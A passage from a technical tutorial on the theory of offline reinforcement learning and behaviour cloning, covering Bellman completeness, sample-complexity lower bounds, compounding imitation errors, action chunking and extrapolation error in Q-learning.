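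Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q methods can diverge even with unlimited data and a realisable class that has one parameter. In a two-state example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The model can represent any pair of values of the form $(\theta, 2\theta)$, which includes the right answer, $\theta = 0$. If $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, each state's target is 0.9 times the value of state 2, or 1.8. With equal data on both states, the closest fit to $(1.8, 1.8)$ is $\theta = 1.08$. Each later pass multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08 again, so after 50 passes it is about 47.

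The trouble is that the target $(1.8, 1.8)$ lies outside the class. Bellman completeness is the assumption that this never happens:

$$\mathcal{T}f \in \mathcal{F} \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \mathcal{T}f(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\right].$$

In words, one Bellman update of any candidate gives another candidate. (To evaluate a fixed policy, replace the maximum with that policy's own choice.)

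Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging the class can break it. In the two-state example, a class containing only $(0,0)$ is complete. Enlarging it to all pairs $(\theta, 2\theta)$ makes it incomplete, and enlarging it again to all pairs of numbers restores completeness. Jiang and Xie point out that a bigger model, the standard fix for a poor fit in supervised learning, may satisfy the assumption less well than the one it replaces.

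### Lower bounds that apply to every method

A different algorithm could solve the two-state problem easily, so researchers looked for problems that no algorithm can solve, even under assumptions as favourable to the learner as possible.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. They prove that estimating a policy's value can still take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

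Their construction amplifies small differences in value. Each step has $d/2$ ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. The special state's features are a blend of the ordinary ones, scaled so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. One of the two actions always leads to the next special state. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ with each step back from the end, because of unobserved rewards in the special states. With $d = 8$, they double. Over ten steps, an average final reward of 1/1,024 becomes a value of 1 at the start, while an average of 0 stays 0. The final rewards are random draws of +1 and −1, so distinguishing those two averages takes on the order of a million samples. With 50 steps, the same test takes about $10^{30}$.

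Unlike the bridge question, this one could be answered with enough data, but nobody could collect that much. Either of two extra assumptions reduces the amount required. The first is that the data are close enough to what the policy would visit, which keeps the amplification of errors small. The second is Bellman completeness for the policy, which puts every regression target within the function class, so errors from different steps add up instead of multiplying.

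That example depends on sampling noise, but the result in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) does not. The learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at every recorded pair, and a helper who knows the whole family of problems has picked the best pairs to record. Even with these advantages and an optimal Q-function that is linear in known features, the learner can still need roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ pairs in problems without a fixed end.

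In Zanette's construction, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The other actions are points in a $d$-dimensional ball, and none of them gives a reward, except possibly those in a small cap around an unknown direction $w$. Heading straight for $w$ has value 1 if the cap gives a reward and 0 if it doesn't. The ball has exponentially many such caps, so a dataset with fewer points than caps misses at least one. The data would be the same whether or not the missed cap gives a reward, as in the bridge example.

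The transition probabilities do depend on $w$, though, so a learner can use the data to locate the untested cap exactly, even though the data contain no test of it. A learner that could still act would test the cap directly, and $d+1$ policies would be enough. With $d = 21$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 22 policies, compared with a fixed dataset of more than 200 billion pairs. A fixed horizon also removes the difficulty when observations are exact, because the learner can work backwards and needs only $dH$ well-chosen pairs.

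Both constructions leave relevant states out of the data, but offline learning can be hard even with good coverage, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and the class contains two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for all policies. The learner still needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large.

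In the example, ignoring discounting, one action gives a known reward of 3/8. The other leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a large pool. States in the subset lead to a reward of 1 with probability $\alpha$. The remaining states in the pool, which no policy can reach, lead to an outcome $Z$ with probability $\beta$. In one world, the subset is half the pool, $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\beta = 3/4$. In the other, it is a quarter of the pool and both probabilities are 1/2. The second action is therefore worth 1/4 in the first world and 1/2 in the second, so the learner has to know which world it is in to choose the better action.

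The data sample the whole pool evenly. In both worlds, 1/8 of the samples from the pool lead to the reward and 3/8 lead to $Z$, so simple counts cannot distinguish the worlds. The learner must find one entry in which the second action led to some state and another that starts from that state. In a large pool such matches are rare. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage because the samples from unreachable states create the confusion, and the problem would be trivial without them. They also prove a version for data generated by real policies, where the number of samples must be polynomial in $S$ or exponential in either the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

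Bellman completeness rules out this example. Updating the first world's value function with the second world's transitions gives 1/2 inside the subset and 1/6 outside it, which neither candidate matches. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset, so it would no longer be small. The alternative remedy is pushforward coverage, a stronger kind of coverage which requires that no single transition lead to a state much more often than that state appears in the data.

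### Results from 2025 and 2026

Expert data rarely cover all policies, so results for data that cover only the best policy matter in practice. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that Bellman completeness and single-policy coverage are not enough if the function class is only known to contain $Q^*$.

In one example, two opening actions give average rewards of $1/2$ and $1/2 + \Delta$. The better one eventually leads to a state where a familiar action, $z$, gives 1. The other leads to a state where $z$ gives 0 and two untried actions give 1 and −2, in an unknown order. $Q^*$ is the value under perfect play afterwards, so the openings have nearly equal values of $3/2 + \Delta$ and $3/2$. But a sensible learner will play only $z$, and it loses more than one point by choosing the wrong opening. The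 learner can therefore know $Q^*$ almost exactly and still not know which opening is safe. Telling the openings apart by their rewards takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or a million for $\Delta = 0.001$. Tracing where each one leads doesn't help when many intermediate states separate the opening from its destination.

Liu and colleagues also collect what is known about other combinations:

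| The class contains | Further condition | Coverage | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | None | Pushforward | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$ for every policy | None | All policies | No |
| $Q^*$ | Bellman completeness | All policies | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$ | Bellman completeness | Best policy | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | Bellman completeness, linear class | Best policy | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | Bellman completeness, general class | Best policy | No |

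The learner succeeds in the fourth row's setting but fails in the last row's because $Q^\pi$ lets it evaluate the cautious policy it will follow. Liu and colleagues show that it can also succeed in the last row's setting under other conditions, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy.

Most of these results treat the data as separate transitions, but demonstrations usually come as whole runs. In the example of Foster and colleagues, a whole run would show a reachable state together with what followed it, so the learner would not have to match them up. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that whole runs make evaluation feasible when Q-functions are linear, the horizon is fixed and the concentrability coefficient is bounded. The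 combination of assumptions that most resembles a set of good demonstrations is a class that can represent every policy's values and data that cover only one policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory*, found no theory for learning from policy-generated data under these assumptions, but suspects that they are sufficient.

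## How copying errors grow during a run

In the bridge example, falling back on the main road assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. A clone trained on 100 runs makes occasional mistakes, and how much harm each one does depends on whether the cart gets back on course.

We can measure the effect of copying errors by giving the cart one point for every step it drives correctly, so the expert scores $H$ on a route of $H$ steps. On the states the expert visits, the clone picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$.

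### The quadratic bound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that such a clone can lose on the order of $\epsilon H^2$ points. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done everything the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert would have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most $\epsilon$.
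2. The probability that a mistake has happened by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$.
3. In the worst case, the cart never recovers and scores nothing from the mistake onwards. The expected loss at step $t$ is then at most $t\epsilon$.

Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\epsilon \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the cart never recovers from a mistake. It is still on course after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, so the expected number of lost steps is $H - \sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.99^t$, which is 10.9 at $H = 50$ and 37.2 at $H = 100$. If the cart corrects every mistake immediately, each mistake costs one step, and the expected loss is $\epsilon H$, which is 0.5 steps at $H = 50$ and 1 at $H = 100$. Doubling the route therefore multiplies the expected loss by 3.4 without recovery, compared with 2 when the cart recovers.

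*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that quadratic growth does occur in some problems with only three states. The quadratic bound motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the clone reaches.

### Counting mistakes by the run

The quadratic bound takes $\epsilon$ as given, but in practice $\epsilon$ depends on the data. The usual analysis adds a second bound, which puts $\epsilon$ on the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$ after training on $n$ runs, where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies. Together, the two bounds give a loss of order $H^2 \log|\Pi|/n$. Each bound is tight on its own, but their worst cases are quite different.

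The worst case for the second bound is a clone whose mistakes all fall in a few rare runs. Suppose 1% of runs are icy, and the clone gets every step wrong on ice but drives perfectly otherwise. Then $\epsilon = 0.01$, but the clone loses only half a step per 50-step run on average.

Quadratic growth requires mistakes to be spread thinly over many runs, as in the cart calculation, where 39.5% of 50-step runs contain a mistake. That clone would disagree with the expert at least once in about 40 of the 100 recorded runs, so training would normally favour a policy that fits those runs better.

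Counting the runs that contain any disagreement therefore makes more sense. Suppose the expert is deterministic, $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, and some candidate departs from that policy in a fraction $\rho$ of runs. The chance that this candidate matches all $n$ recorded runs is $(1-\rho)^n$. With 1,000 candidates and 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that any candidate matching the whole record departs from the expert in at most 9.9% of new runs. A departure loses at most the whole score, so the expected loss is at most about 5 steps at $H = 50$ and 10 at $H = 100$. Putting $\epsilon = 0.099$ into the quadratic formula instead gives a bound of 126 lost steps at $H = 50$, which is useless because the route has only 50 steps.

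Foster and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about log loss, the negative log-probability that behaviour cloning usually minimises. They measure how far apart two policies are by the squared Hellinger distance between the runs they produce:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

This is 0 if the two policies produce every run with the same probability, and 2 if they never produce the same run. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

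- The log loss summed over a run is the negative log-probability of the whole run, apart from factors for the world's responses, which are the same for every policy. Minimising it therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. Standard results for this kind of fitting give $D_H^2 \le 2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- When the expert is deterministic, $D_H^2$ is at least $\rho/4$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a run contains a disagreement.
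- The value of $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the clone is driving, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. This lets the proof switch from the clone's states to the expert's without picking up a factor of $H$.
- A run without a disagreement costs nothing, and any other run costs at most $R$, the largest possible total reward.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, then,

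$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi) \;\le\; R\rho \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2 \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon can still affect the loss through $R$ or $\Pi$. If every step is worth one point, $R = H$. If each step also has its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, and the rate is again quadratic in $H$. A policy that uses the same parameters at every step avoids this second factor of $H$, and Foster and colleagues observe that almost all practical imitation learning works this way. The table gives the order of the expected loss, ignoring constants and logarithms of $n$. Here $L = \log|\Pi|$, and $L_1$ is the same quantity for the candidates at a single step.

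| | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters per step | Stochastic expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $RL/n$ | $HRL_1/n$ | $R\sqrt{L/n}$ |
| Up to 1 per step | $HL/n$ | $H^2L_1/n$ | $H\sqrt{L/n}$ |

The linear rate for deterministic experts is the best possible in general, even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

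The counting argument works for any method that reproduces every recorded action, but an imperfect fit does less harm under log loss. If the optimiser stops slightly short of the best fit, the resulting drop in performance can grow with $H$ when training minimises the number of wrong actions, but not when it minimises log loss.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues recorded runs by an expert network and trained a fresh network of the same design to copy them, so the class contained the expert. In two of the tasks, they raised $H$ from 50 to 500 while scaling the rewards to keep the expert's average total at 1. The clone's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks. It fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

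The results differed on a language task in which a small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets by closing them in the right order. The shortfall rose with $H$, which is consistent with the theory because longer strings require a more complex policy and so a larger $L$. A rough measure of complexity based on the expert network's weights also rose with $H$.

### Stochastic experts and classes that miss the expert

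One recorded action is enough to reveal what a deterministic expert does in a state. If the expert brakes on 30% of occasions, the clone has to estimate that 30% from samples, and the error of such an estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues bound the loss, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 L}{n}} + \frac{RL}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected return, added up over a run. It is at most $R^2$, and can be as large as $H^2$ when there is a point for every step. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then grows as $H^2$, compared with $H$ for a deterministic expert. They prove that no method can avoid this in general. But the number grows only as $H$ if no single choice changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount. An optimal expert who varies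 only between equally good actions has $\sigma^2 = 0$, so the first term disappears.

All of these results assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, which *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls impractical. The assumption fails, for example, when a small model copies a much larger one.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the horizon $H$ matters again when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the expert, minimizing log loss can select a policy with a squared distance of order $H\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a best possible squared distance of 0.001 can become 0.05 at $H = 50$ and 0.5 at $H = 500$. Log loss can do even worse if some policies give an action probability zero, because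 a single recorded example of that action makes such a policy's loss infinite, however well it fits the rest of the data.

Rohatgi and colleagues modify log loss to fix the problem with zero probabilities, which leaves a factor of about $H$. They prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step can do better. A method that compares whole runs can reduce the factor to a constant, so the record does contain enough information. But this method requires a difficult optimisation, and under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor, even for a simple class of linear sequence models. When there are only two actions, extra computation can reduce the factor from $H$ to $H/K$ for any fixed $K$.

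### Why continuous actions are different

Counting disagreements works when the cart chooses between left and right, but not when it chooses a steering angle. If the expert steers 3.20 degrees and the clone steers 3.21, that counts as a disagreement, and a similar mismatch will occur at nearly every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a small regression problem. From $n$ exact samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the true values, but in the worst case it almost never matches one exactly. The theory of log loss is therefore not useful for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. The learner's performance depends instead on whether small differences from the expert shrink or grow during the run.

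A system is stable if small disturbances fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this condition. Take two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. For some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 (a fading rate here, not a fraction of runs), the difference between them must satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

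The assumption is that every past difference fades exponentially, both when the system runs without feedback and when the expert controls it. This seems like an ideal setting for imitation.

Even so, "simple" policies fail badly on some problems of this kind. A simple policy reacts only to the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. For any method that outputs a simple policy, the worst-case error when the policy is run is at least a constant times $1.05^H\epsilon_n$, up to a cap that depends on how sharply the average action can curve as the state changes. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

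If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be $2^H$, again up to a cap. This holds for every method and every kind of policy, including random policies and those with memory, as long as the state has at least on the order of $\log H$ dimensions. If $\epsilon_n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, each extra step doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the same guarantee.

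These are worst cases. Walker2d has six continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth there in runs of up to 500 steps.

### Two systems with the same record

The proof for stable systems has the same basic structure as the bridge argument, with two possible worlds that produce the same record. Let the state be a pair $(x, y)$. At each step, multiply it by a matrix $A$ and add the action, which the expert computes by multiplying the state by a matrix $K$. One of the pairs in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues is

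$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},\quad K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.4 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},\quad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both systems converge to zero without control. They also behave identically under their own experts, because $A_1 + K_1 = A_2 + K_2$. Each step sets $x$ to 0 and shrinks $y$ to a fifth of its size. The demonstrations start with $x = 0$ and stay there, so the expert's action is $(-0.6y,\, 0)$ in both systems and the records are identical.

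The clone learns that action correctly, but it also needs a response to $x$ in case $x$ moves away from 0. Suppose it adds $ax$ to the first part of its action. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.4 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.9$ in the second. For $x$ to shrink in both systems, both multipliers must lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they always differ by 2.3. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. After 50 steps in either system, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1.08.

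Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but the clone would then ignore the demonstrations, which show an action of $-0.6y$. Copying that action makes the first system unstable, because that system is stable only when $x$ and $y$ act on each other, and the copied action cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$.

A clone could learn these linear rules exactly, and then $x$ would never leave 0. The full construction therefore starts half the runs in another region, where the expert has to cancel a complicated curve that $n$ demonstrations cannot determine exactly. The clone's small error there pushes $x$ away from 0 on the first step, and the multiplier makes this deviation grow on later steps.

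The argument places conditions only on the trained policy, so it applies to offline RL as well as to cloning. Rewards don't help, because both worlds have the same cost function and the expert's recorded cost is always zero. Better coverage doesn't help either, because optimal expert data already have the best possible score on the usual measure ($C^*$). The learner cannot fall back on the expert's behaviour, as it could in the bridge example, because it cannot reproduce that behaviour exactly. A learner that knew the system's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

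### Policies that escape the bound

The lower bound for stable systems depends on the policy being simple, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the next state is either $2x + u$ or $-2x + u$, and the learner doesn't know which. A fixed response $u = kx$ multiplies the state by $k + 2$ or $k - 2$, and at least one of these factors has absolute value 2 or more. But a policy that alternates between $u = 2x$ and $u = -2x$ brings the state to 0 within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can also work out the sign from the previous step.

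Randomness can also help if it depends on the state. Tossing a coin to choose between $2x$ and $-2x$ gives an even chance of reaching 0 at each step, so the chance of still being away from 0 after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. In those rare cases the deviation is enormous, so this works well only if the penalty for a bad run is limited.

This may partly explain the success of diffusion policies, which begin with random noise and refine it into an action over several passes. People usually choose them because they can represent several ways of doing a task. But their randomness can take a different form in each state, so they are not simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a stable system built to be hard to imitate. Errors grew quickly for an ordinary clone trained with squared error, and more slowly for a diffusion policy. Purely random actions eventually did better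 than every learned policy, because the stable system damped each random push. The ordinary clone's error in use rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell, so this standard check would have been misleading. However, they prove that for a broad class of smooth random policies, the error in use still scales worse than the training error, so randomness is not a complete remedy.

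Another option is to divide each continuous action into a finite number of bins, as many robot models based on language-model architectures do. Exact matches are possible again, so log loss makes sense, but rounding adds an error that more data cannot remove. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study when that error stays under control. For stochastic experts with a point available at each step, they bound the loss by order

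$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\epsilon_q,$$

where $\epsilon_q$ is the average rounding error. The system must be stable under the expert, and the policy must choose actions with similar probabilities in neighbouring states. A clone that has drifted slightly off course will then usually do what it would have done on course. Noisy policies often meet this condition. Adding noise to the copy of a deterministic expert has a price, though, because the copy's error is then at least about as large as the noise.

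Cao and Xie also find that the rounding method matters. Equal-width bins limit the error for every action. A learned rounding scheme can be very accurate on the expert's actions but still lose a fixed amount at every step when the policy is run, even in a stable system with a smooth expert. The learner can avoid this by learning a model of the system, simulating the whole run from the starting state, and carrying out the resulting actions without looking at the real state again. The rounding error then adds only order $H\epsilon_q$ to the total loss, but the learner needs a good model of the whole run.

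### Carrying out several actions at once

Action chunking applies a similar idea over shorter periods. The policy observes the current state, predicts the next several actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing the state again. Nearly all large robot policies now do this.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. The error during a run is then at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability.

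In the first of the two matrix systems, a deviation of 1 in $x$ grows to 1.66 after three steps if nothing reacts to it, but falls to 0.91 after ten and 0.18 after twenty. A chunk gives time for this recovery, while a clone that reacts to $x$ at every step interferes with it.

Robot arms are often stable enough for action chunking because a low-level controller moves them to whatever position the policy requests. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

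In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether the policy needs to commit to a block of actions. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks. Libero-90 contains 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and Libero-10 is a smaller set from the same benchmark. In the last column, the policy picks a random delay at each step.

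| Task | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

All the policies in this comparison were diffusion policies, so using diffusion did not make chunking unnecessary.

An older observation can help a policy imitate people who pause partway through a task. When opening a drawer, the human demonstrators reached the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. Adding an image from before the pause helps the policy predict when to pull. Across Libero-90, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did.

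Pauses explain only part of the benefit, since chunking also helped on tasks where the current image predicted the human's actions just as well. Lazzati and colleagues note that older observations also contain less of the clone's accumulated error. They analyse systems that do not amplify differences by themselves, but where a policy that reacts to a deviation can double it at each step. The worst-case growth is of order $2^H$ for a policy that acts on the current state. For both chunked and delayed policies, it is at most of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$, where $k$ is the chunk length or delay. At $H = 50$ and $k = 10$, that reduces the factor from about a quadrillion to 161,000. Both factors are too large to give a useful guarantee, but the comparison shows that a delay can help as much as a chunk.

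On Tool Hang, a fixed delay did clearly worse than chunking, while a random delay did almost as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. Training on chunks teaches a network to predict each action from many earlier moments, and mixing those predictions cancels some of their errors.

In both accounts, a clone can be hurt by reacting immediately to its own latest error. The Libero results are evidence against the idea that it must also commit to a block of actions. Human pauses cannot fully explain why chunking helps either, since Zhang and colleagues saw it help when the expert was a deterministic network that reacted only to the current state.

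### Adding noise to the demonstrations

No choice of policy can avoid exponential error growth in the worst unstable systems, which leaves changing the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin line. The expert must stabilize the system, which may be unstable on its own. The error in use is then at most the training error times a factor that grows linearly with $H$, plus a small term for states near the edge of the region. In the two-matrix example, a few demonstrations with $x$ away from 0 would distinguish the two experts, because one responds with $-1.4x$ and the other with $0.9x$.

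Experts rarely produce such variety on their own, but adding random noise to their actions as they drive can create it. The cart carries out the noisy action and drifts a little, and the expert then demonstrates how to recover. This gives real examples of recovery, whereas Pomerleau had to construct his by shifting camera images.

Zhang and colleagues show that the record should contain the action the expert intended, since the noisy version would teach the clone to copy the noise. Some runs should also have no noise. Noise pushes the expert away from its usual path, and a clone trained only on noisy runs can keep an error on that path that more data will not remove. With half of the runs clean and a suitable noise level, the clone's error in use is at most its training error on this mixture times a factor that grows linearly with $H$. The noise moves the state furthest in the directions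 where errors grow fastest, which is where the clone most needs examples, so it doesn't have to explore every direction equally.

On HalfCheetah, where each action ranges from −1 to 1, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to the expert's actions. Clones trained on the intended actions improved, whereas clones trained on the noisy actions failed badly. With enough noise, the method performed about as well as DAgger, even though it collected all its data before training. The method needs the expert's cooperation while the demonstrations are being recorded, and random pushes may be undesirable on delicate robotic tasks.

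## Why value estimates fail for untried actions

A cloned policy's copying errors cause problems once the policy is running. A method that learns values can go wrong earlier, during training, even though every state it trains on comes from the dataset.

### One update on recorded data

Take the cart's entry for the step just before the fork. It contains a state $s$, an action $a$ (drive on), a reward $r$ of 0 and a next state $s'$ (the fork). A Q-learning update uses the entry as follows:

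1. Compute the network's current estimate, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$.
2. Compute the target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ moves towards the target.

The record contains $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but not $a'$. The maximum in step 2 covers every action available at the fork, including the untried shortcut, so the shortcut's estimated value can affect the target.

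Suppose the fork is the 20th of the 50 steps, there is no discounting, and training has correctly given every recorded step a value of 8. If the network's estimate for the shortcut then drifts up to 12, the error reaches the start after 19 passes, and the estimated value of the route becomes 12, although all 100 recorded runs scored 8.

The training loss does not reveal this failure. Every estimate before the fork equals its target of 12, and the estimate for each recorded action from the fork onwards equals its target of 8. The estimates therefore satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on all 5,000 recorded steps, yet the finished policy turns onto the bridge.

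### Extrapolation, selection and bootstrapping

Three things combine in this failure, and each does something different.

The errors in these value estimates come from extrapolation. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term "extrapolation error" and traced it to several related causes. The data may contain nothing close to the action, or too few examples to show how often each next state follows. The examples may also be so rare that the network fits them badly, because it fits common entries most closely.

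Extrapolation can ruin a policy even when the data are optimal and the learned values are correct for every recorded state-action pair. In an example by Fujimoto and colleagues, action B in state 0 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, and action A in state 1 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The best policy alternates between them, and the record contains one example of each step. The learner estimates an action's value in a new state from the states where that action was recorded. Each action appears only once, so it gets the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that value is 5.26 for B and 4.74 for A. The learned policy therefore chooses B in state 1 too, where B earns nothing and leads back to state 1. It collects one reward and then stays in state 1 forever.

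Selection makes the errors lean one way. A network's guesses about untried actions could be too low as often as too high, but the maximum picks out the high ones. Imagine that the fork has ten untried side roads, each really worth 5. The network's estimates for them are independent and correct on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is then 8.1 on average, and it beats the main road's 8 about half the time. With 100 side roads, the highest estimate averages 10 and almost always beats the main road. (In process control, where programs usually minimise cost, the lowest estimate wins, so *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same problem as underestimation.)

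With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the learner can't compare every option. Actor-critic methods train a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to output actions that the critic scores highly. Training therefore pushes the actor toward actions whose values the critic overestimates. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an overestimate of an unseen action raises the training target, and the inflated values lead the actor to choose more such actions.

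Bootstrapping spreads the error to other states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, track it with an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error in the estimate after pass $k$, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the new error from that pass, meaning the gap between the fitted value and its exact Bellman target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

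The error in each estimate can include the worst error at the next state, slightly discounted, plus a new error $\delta_k$. Training keeps $\delta_k$ small for recorded state-action pairs but does nothing to reduce it for untried actions, whose errors can still enter the maximum.

If the learner trained on complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets, the estimate of 12 for the shortcut would not spread to the recorded steps before the fork, which would keep their correct value of 8. A policy that chose the highest estimate would still take the shortcut at the fork. If the learner bootstrapped but used the expert's recorded next action instead of the maximum, the 12 would never enter a target, and the learner would estimate the expert's value, which is 8 throughout.

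### When the estimates never settle

So far, the estimate for the shortcut has stayed at 12. In a neural network, different estimates share weights, so raising one can raise another. Suppose the estimate for the shortcut is always 1.5 times the estimate for step 19. The pass that raises step 19 from 8 to 12 then also raises the shortcut from 12 to 18. The next pass raises step 19 to 18 and the shortcut to 27, and both estimates keep growing.

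The smallest version of this problem is the earlier two-state example, with one adjustable number, $w$, estimated values of $w$ and $2w$, and a correct answer of $w = 0$. This time, the record contains only the transition from the state valued at $w$ to the state valued at $2w$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is

$$0 + 0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w.$$

Each full fit therefore replaces $w$ with $1.98w$. Starting from 1, the estimate grows to 1.98, 3.92 and 7.76, and reaches about 926 after ten fits. Smaller steps only slow this growth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) shows that the update on this transition is proportional to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, which pushes $w$ away from zero whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

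The values diverge because raising $w$ to meet the target raises the target by nearly twice as much, and the record contains no transition from the second state that would lower its value. This happens even though the example involves no maximum and no choice of action.

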